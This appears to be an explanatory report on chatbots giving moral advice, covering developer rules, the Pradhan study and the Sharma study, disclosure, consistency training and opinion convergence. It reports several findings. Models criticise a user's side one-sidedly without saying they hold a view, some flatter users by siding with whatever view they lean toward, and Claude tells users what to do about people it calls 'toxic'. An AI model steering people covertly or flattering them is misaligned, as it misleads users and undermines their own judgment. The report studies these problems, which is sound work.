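Users can check some of the facts behind a chatbot's moral advice, just as they can check a claim about a drug against its label. Someone deciding whether to report a colleague's fraud, for example, may need to know if a confidentiality agreement forbids it, and can find out by reading a law the chatbot cites. But they can't look up whether loyalty to the colleague matters more than the harm the fraud causes.

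Confidence figures carry over to moral advice even less well. If a chatbot is "80% sure" that the person should report the fraud, the figure could mean that it gives this verdict in eight attempts out of ten, that eight people in ten would agree, or that the moral claim has an 80% chance of being true. Researchers can measure the first two, but they can't calibrate the third because people don't agree on which moral answers are right. Grading that penalizes errors also depends on that agreement.

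A remedy for false facts works if people end up right more often. For moral advice, researchers need another measure, such as how much people's judgments differ after chatbots give them opposite answers, or whether people still stand by their decisions weeks later.

### What developers tell chatbots to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, when a user asks a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". But it should say plainly that fundamental human rights violations such as slavery are wrong, and it should answer directly when a question has no real moral ambiguity.

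In one of the document's examples, a user has doubts about a boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him. In the approved reply, the chatbot says that only the user can decide and asks when the feelings began to change. Answering "yes" counts as a violation. But OpenAI also forbids the chatbot from avoiding a topic because it is controversial, or from steering users through selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints.

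Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can change the default rule against taking a stance. In another example, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction. OpenAI published a newer version of the document in August 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character it wants the model to have. In the document, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own choices and never to assume that an unhelpful reply is automatically safe. As a test for manipulation, Anthropic suggests that Claude consider whether it would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was trying to influence them.

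The constitution prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, meaning that the chatbot should present balanced perspectives and not advocate one. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that the document's values are distinctly Western and liberal and center on the independent individual. A rule against taking sides can therefore express a moral outlook. For example, someone raised to settle family matters with their elders might find it strange to be told "only you can decide".

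### Whether chatbots follow the rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully follow its rules, partly because training can't cover every situation. OpenAI released a set of compliance tests at the same time and reports broad improvement across its models.

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) independently tested six models' advice on 220 contested questions, including 50 moral dilemmas. They first made each model choose between two opposing answers to a question and treated its usual choice as its position. Then, in new conversations, they posed as users who leaned toward one answer or the other and asked for help with the same question. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favored the tested model's position.

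Let a be the score when the user leans toward the model's position, and b the score when the user leans against it. Then:

influence of the model's position = (a + b) / 2

influence of the user's lean = (a − b) / 2

A model that always agrees with the user scores +4 when the user leans one way and −4 when the user leans the other, so its own position has an influence of 0 and the user's lean has an influence of 4. For a model that always argues for its own position, these values are reversed. A model that never takes a side, which is roughly what OpenAI asks for by default, scores 0 on both.

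On public policy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra mostly sided with whichever view the user leaned toward, while Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. On the moral dilemmas, every model pushed its own position more than four times as hard as on public policy. One reason may be that companies test for political bias and publish the results, while Pradhan and colleagues found no comparable evaluation of advice on contested moral questions.

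The models seldom said that they were taking a side. When the user leaned against the model's position, 46% of replies criticized the user's side one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned toward it. These are the results for all five topics, which also included etiquette, software choices and how far to rely on AI:

| Model | States a view as its own when advising on the user's own decision | Criticizes the user's side when discussing a general question | States a view as its own in those critical replies |
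|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 54% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 27% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14% | 29% | 8% |
| Ministral 14B | 12% | 13% | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 2% | 40% | 1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 1% | 19% | 0% |

One-sided criticism without disclosure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule against selective emphasis or with Anthropic's test for manipulation. However, the simulated users always said which way they leaned, and the researchers used only one English template for each kind of request. They also turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so the models might behave differently in ordinary use.

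Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships. In some conversations, Claude called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about them without asking what the users valued. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

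These conversations took place before Anthropic published the new constitution, so they don't test whether it works. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe signs of these problems, so a company that trains on such ratings may teach its chatbot to make people's decisions for them.

### One dilemma, three replies

In this constructed example, Dana sees her friend Priya's boyfriend kissing someone else in a restaurant, and asks a chatbot whether to tell Priya.

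If the chatbot gives a verdict, it might advise Dana to tell Priya soon, in private, and to describe only what she saw. Dana then only has to decide whether to follow the advice and how to phrase what she says. The reply is quick and practical, but it assumes that the couple have agreed to be exclusive. Dana also cannot tell whether a second attempt would have produced the opposite advice.

A balanced reply gives arguments for both choices. Priya may be about to move in with him and would want to know, and she may feel betrayed if she learns later that Dana kept quiet. But Dana may have misunderstood what she saw, and Priya may blame her for interfering. Dana now has considerations she might have missed, but she still has to weigh them, which may be what she wanted help with.

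Before giving advice, a chatbot might ask how sure Dana is, whether the couple are exclusive, whether Priya has ever said she would want to be told, and whether the boyfriend might become violent. One of Dana's answers may settle the matter. For example, if Priya once made her promise to speak up about exactly this, Dana may not need any further advice. But if Dana can't answer the questions, they don't help her decide.

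Each of these replies has some influence on Dana. The stronger arguments can come last in a balanced reply, and asking "How sure are you?" may raise a doubt that Dana didn't have.

### Declining, balancing and asking

A chatbot that declines to give moral verdicts can't sway users with them. Krügel and colleagues see two problems with this approach. Chatbots may fail to recognize a moral question, and everyday decisions raise so many moral questions that a chatbot that always declined to judge them would be "fairly useless".

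Recognition seems easiest when the user openly hands over a big decision. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether chatbots support users' control over their own lives, had users ask a model to make an important life decision and say that they would act on the answer. In early tests the models consistently left the decision to the user, so a harder version added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. But someone who asks a chatbot what to text a difficult sister may not mention any decision, even though the chatbot's draft can make one for them.

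The models can give balanced answers. When Pradhan and colleagues asked for the best case for a given side, all six models argued either side at close to full strength, with almost no trace of their own positions. Users can therefore get the other side by asking for it. In Jørgensen's *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?* (2023), Andreas Ostermaier, one of the researchers behind the trolley experiments, recommends doing this, trying another chatbot and talking to other people.

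The effect of balance on users is less clear. Someone who has already decided may see a list of pros and cons as permission. A recommendation at the end could undo the balance, since in the experiments on moral advice, recommendations without reasons changed people's judgments about as much as those with reasons. Balance can also mislead when one side has a much better case.

Chatbots could remove one cause of unstable advice by asking for missing facts instead of assuming them. A chatbot may give opposite verdicts, for example, because it assumed in one conversation that a couple were exclusive and in another that they weren't. The closest evidence comes from Hua and colleagues' four medical cases, in which an instruction to ask questions first stopped premature home-care advice, though no patients took part. Questions also take time, and they can lead users to reveal more about other people,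 such as Priya and her boyfriend, who haven't agreed to it.

No published experiment appears to have compared what users decide about the same moral dilemma after a chatbot responds with a verdict, a refusal, a balanced answer or questions. The arguments for each style therefore rely on how models behave and on experiments designed for other purposes.

### Labels, consistency and literacy

Researchers have tested disclosure on users more than any other remedy, with disappointing results. Telling people that the adviser was ChatGPT did not remove its influence on their moral judgments. Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues in which warning people that a chatbot was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but did not reliably reduce its effect on them. Labels alone are weak protection, but they are easy to add, and people have a right to know what they are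 talking to.

Pradhan and colleagues propose that models also disclose when their own position is shaping the advice. They don't expect disclosure to cancel the influence, but a user like Dana would at least know that the reply favors one side and that she could ask for the other. Nobody seems to have tested this on people seeking moral advice.

Consistency training changes the model rather than the user. A developer writes several versions of a dilemma that differ only in irrelevant ways and rewards the model for treating them alike. In 2025, Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to respond the same way with and without irrelevant additions to a prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and reported less sycophancy. With moral dilemmas, the developer must also make a moral judgment about which differences are irrelevant.

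The training also doesn't determine what the consistent advice should be. If the user's lean makes no difference, then a = b in the formulas above and the lean's influence is zero, but the influence of the model's own position can still be anything from zero to the maximum. A chatbot that always advises people to reveal an affair is therefore consistent, and so is one that never takes a side. Training could raise a model's share of "tell her" answers from 60% to 100% without making the advice any better.

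Pradhan and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of three open models that showed whether the model's position matched the user's. Counteracting this pattern when the positions differed made the models favor their own side less, though one model barely changed. But the replies moved toward agreement with the user rather than neutrality. A developer who uses this method to stop a chatbot from imposing its views may get one that flatters people instead.

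Krügel and colleagues put more hope in users. They want people to have digital literacy, meaning a basic understanding of how chatbots work and where they fail, and ethical literacy, which includes having firm moral convictions. They argue that people without a settled moral view are the easiest to sway, whoever advises them. Ostermaier would start teaching both kinds of literacy at school.

They did not test either kind of literacy, but their experiments give a reason to doubt that a little digital literacy is enough. They told participants that ChatGPT was a chatbot that used deep learning to talk like a human, and its advice still had a large effect. bidt, the Bavarian research institute that funded their work, acknowledges this limit but hopes a deeper understanding will help.

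Some indirect evidence supports teaching ethical literacy. Ikeda found that following advice was linked to worry about making wrong decisions, not to trust in AI, which suggests that uncertainty about the decision matters more than naivety about the technology. But firm convictions can be wrong, and someone who never changes their mind is also closed to good advice. Teaching ethics also takes years, and schools would have to agree on what to teach.

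### Should chatbots give moral advice at all?

Opponents argue that a chatbot is the wrong kind of adviser, however good its answers sound. Ostermaier points out that a chatbot can't take responsibility for the decisions people make on its advice. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their own values, so a chatbot that substitutes its judgment for the user's can do harm even if the advice is well meant. They accept some deference, since adults can choose to defer to others without losing touch with their values.

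Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* adds that people who discuss a moral problem often want closeness more than instruction. Confiding in someone builds a relationship, and people tend to underestimate how much they will enjoy a serious talk with a friend. The article also argues that people are poor judges of advice. In experiments with a word game, players coached by top scorers did no better than those coached by low scorers. This is a good reason to be cautious about high ratings for chatbots' moral advice, but it applies equally to advice from human experts.

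One argument for allowing chatbots to give moral advice is that some people have nobody else to ask, and others can't ask safely. If Dana consults a mutual friend, she spreads the story before she has decided whether to tell Priya. A teenager with a question about their parents' religion may not be able to raise it at home. If a chatbot refuses to help, they may have to decide alone, and Anthropic's constitution treats failing to offer useful perspectives as a real drawback.

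How much weight this deserves depends on how many users have no other source of advice, and there is little evidence on that. In the survey by Zheng and colleagues, people who sought moral advice from chatbots tended to seek it from many other sources too, so for many the chatbot probably adds to other advice rather than replacing it. No study has followed isolated people to see whether a chatbot's advice left them better off. The two sides also agree more than they seem to, since Scientific American's article tells readers to ask a friend as well as a chatbot, not to avoid chatbots altogether. That is good advice for people who have a friend to ask.

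### One adviser for everyone

Making chatbots more consistent could make moral opinion more uniform. Pradhan and colleagues warn that someone who keeps consulting the same chatbot may drift toward its positions without noticing. If millions of people use that chatbot, their opinions may converge.

Suppose 60 out of 100 people in Dana's situation would tell the friend, 40 would keep quiet, and a fifth of each group would follow whatever advice they got. If a chatbot always advises telling, eight of the 40 change their minds, and the split becomes 68 to 32. If it advises telling 60% of the time, at random, and keeping quiet otherwise, about five people switch in each direction and the split stays at 60 to 40. The inconsistent chatbot preserves the range of opinion, but the views of the 20 people who follow its advice are decided by chance.

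The variety of chatbots only partly protects against users' moral opinions converging. Pradhan and colleagues found that models from different companies express different positions, and that some mostly agree with the view the user already leans toward, which would reinforce existing differences of opinion. But competition preserves this variety only while people use different chatbots, and the opinions of each chatbot's users could still converge. A chatbot that agrees with everyone also doesn't help them think.

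Another reply is that agreement isn't always bad. Few people regret that opinion on slavery has become more uniform, and newspapers, churches and schools have long pushed people toward shared views. But these institutions' positions are usually public, so people can dispute them, while the models' positions in this test were mostly unstated.

A chatbot could also use a consistent method but leave the decision to the user. If it asked everyone in Dana's position the same questions, people with different friends and values could still reach different decisions. Pradhan and colleagues measured models' replies, not users' opinions, so it is unknown whether chatbots are already making people's moral views more alike.
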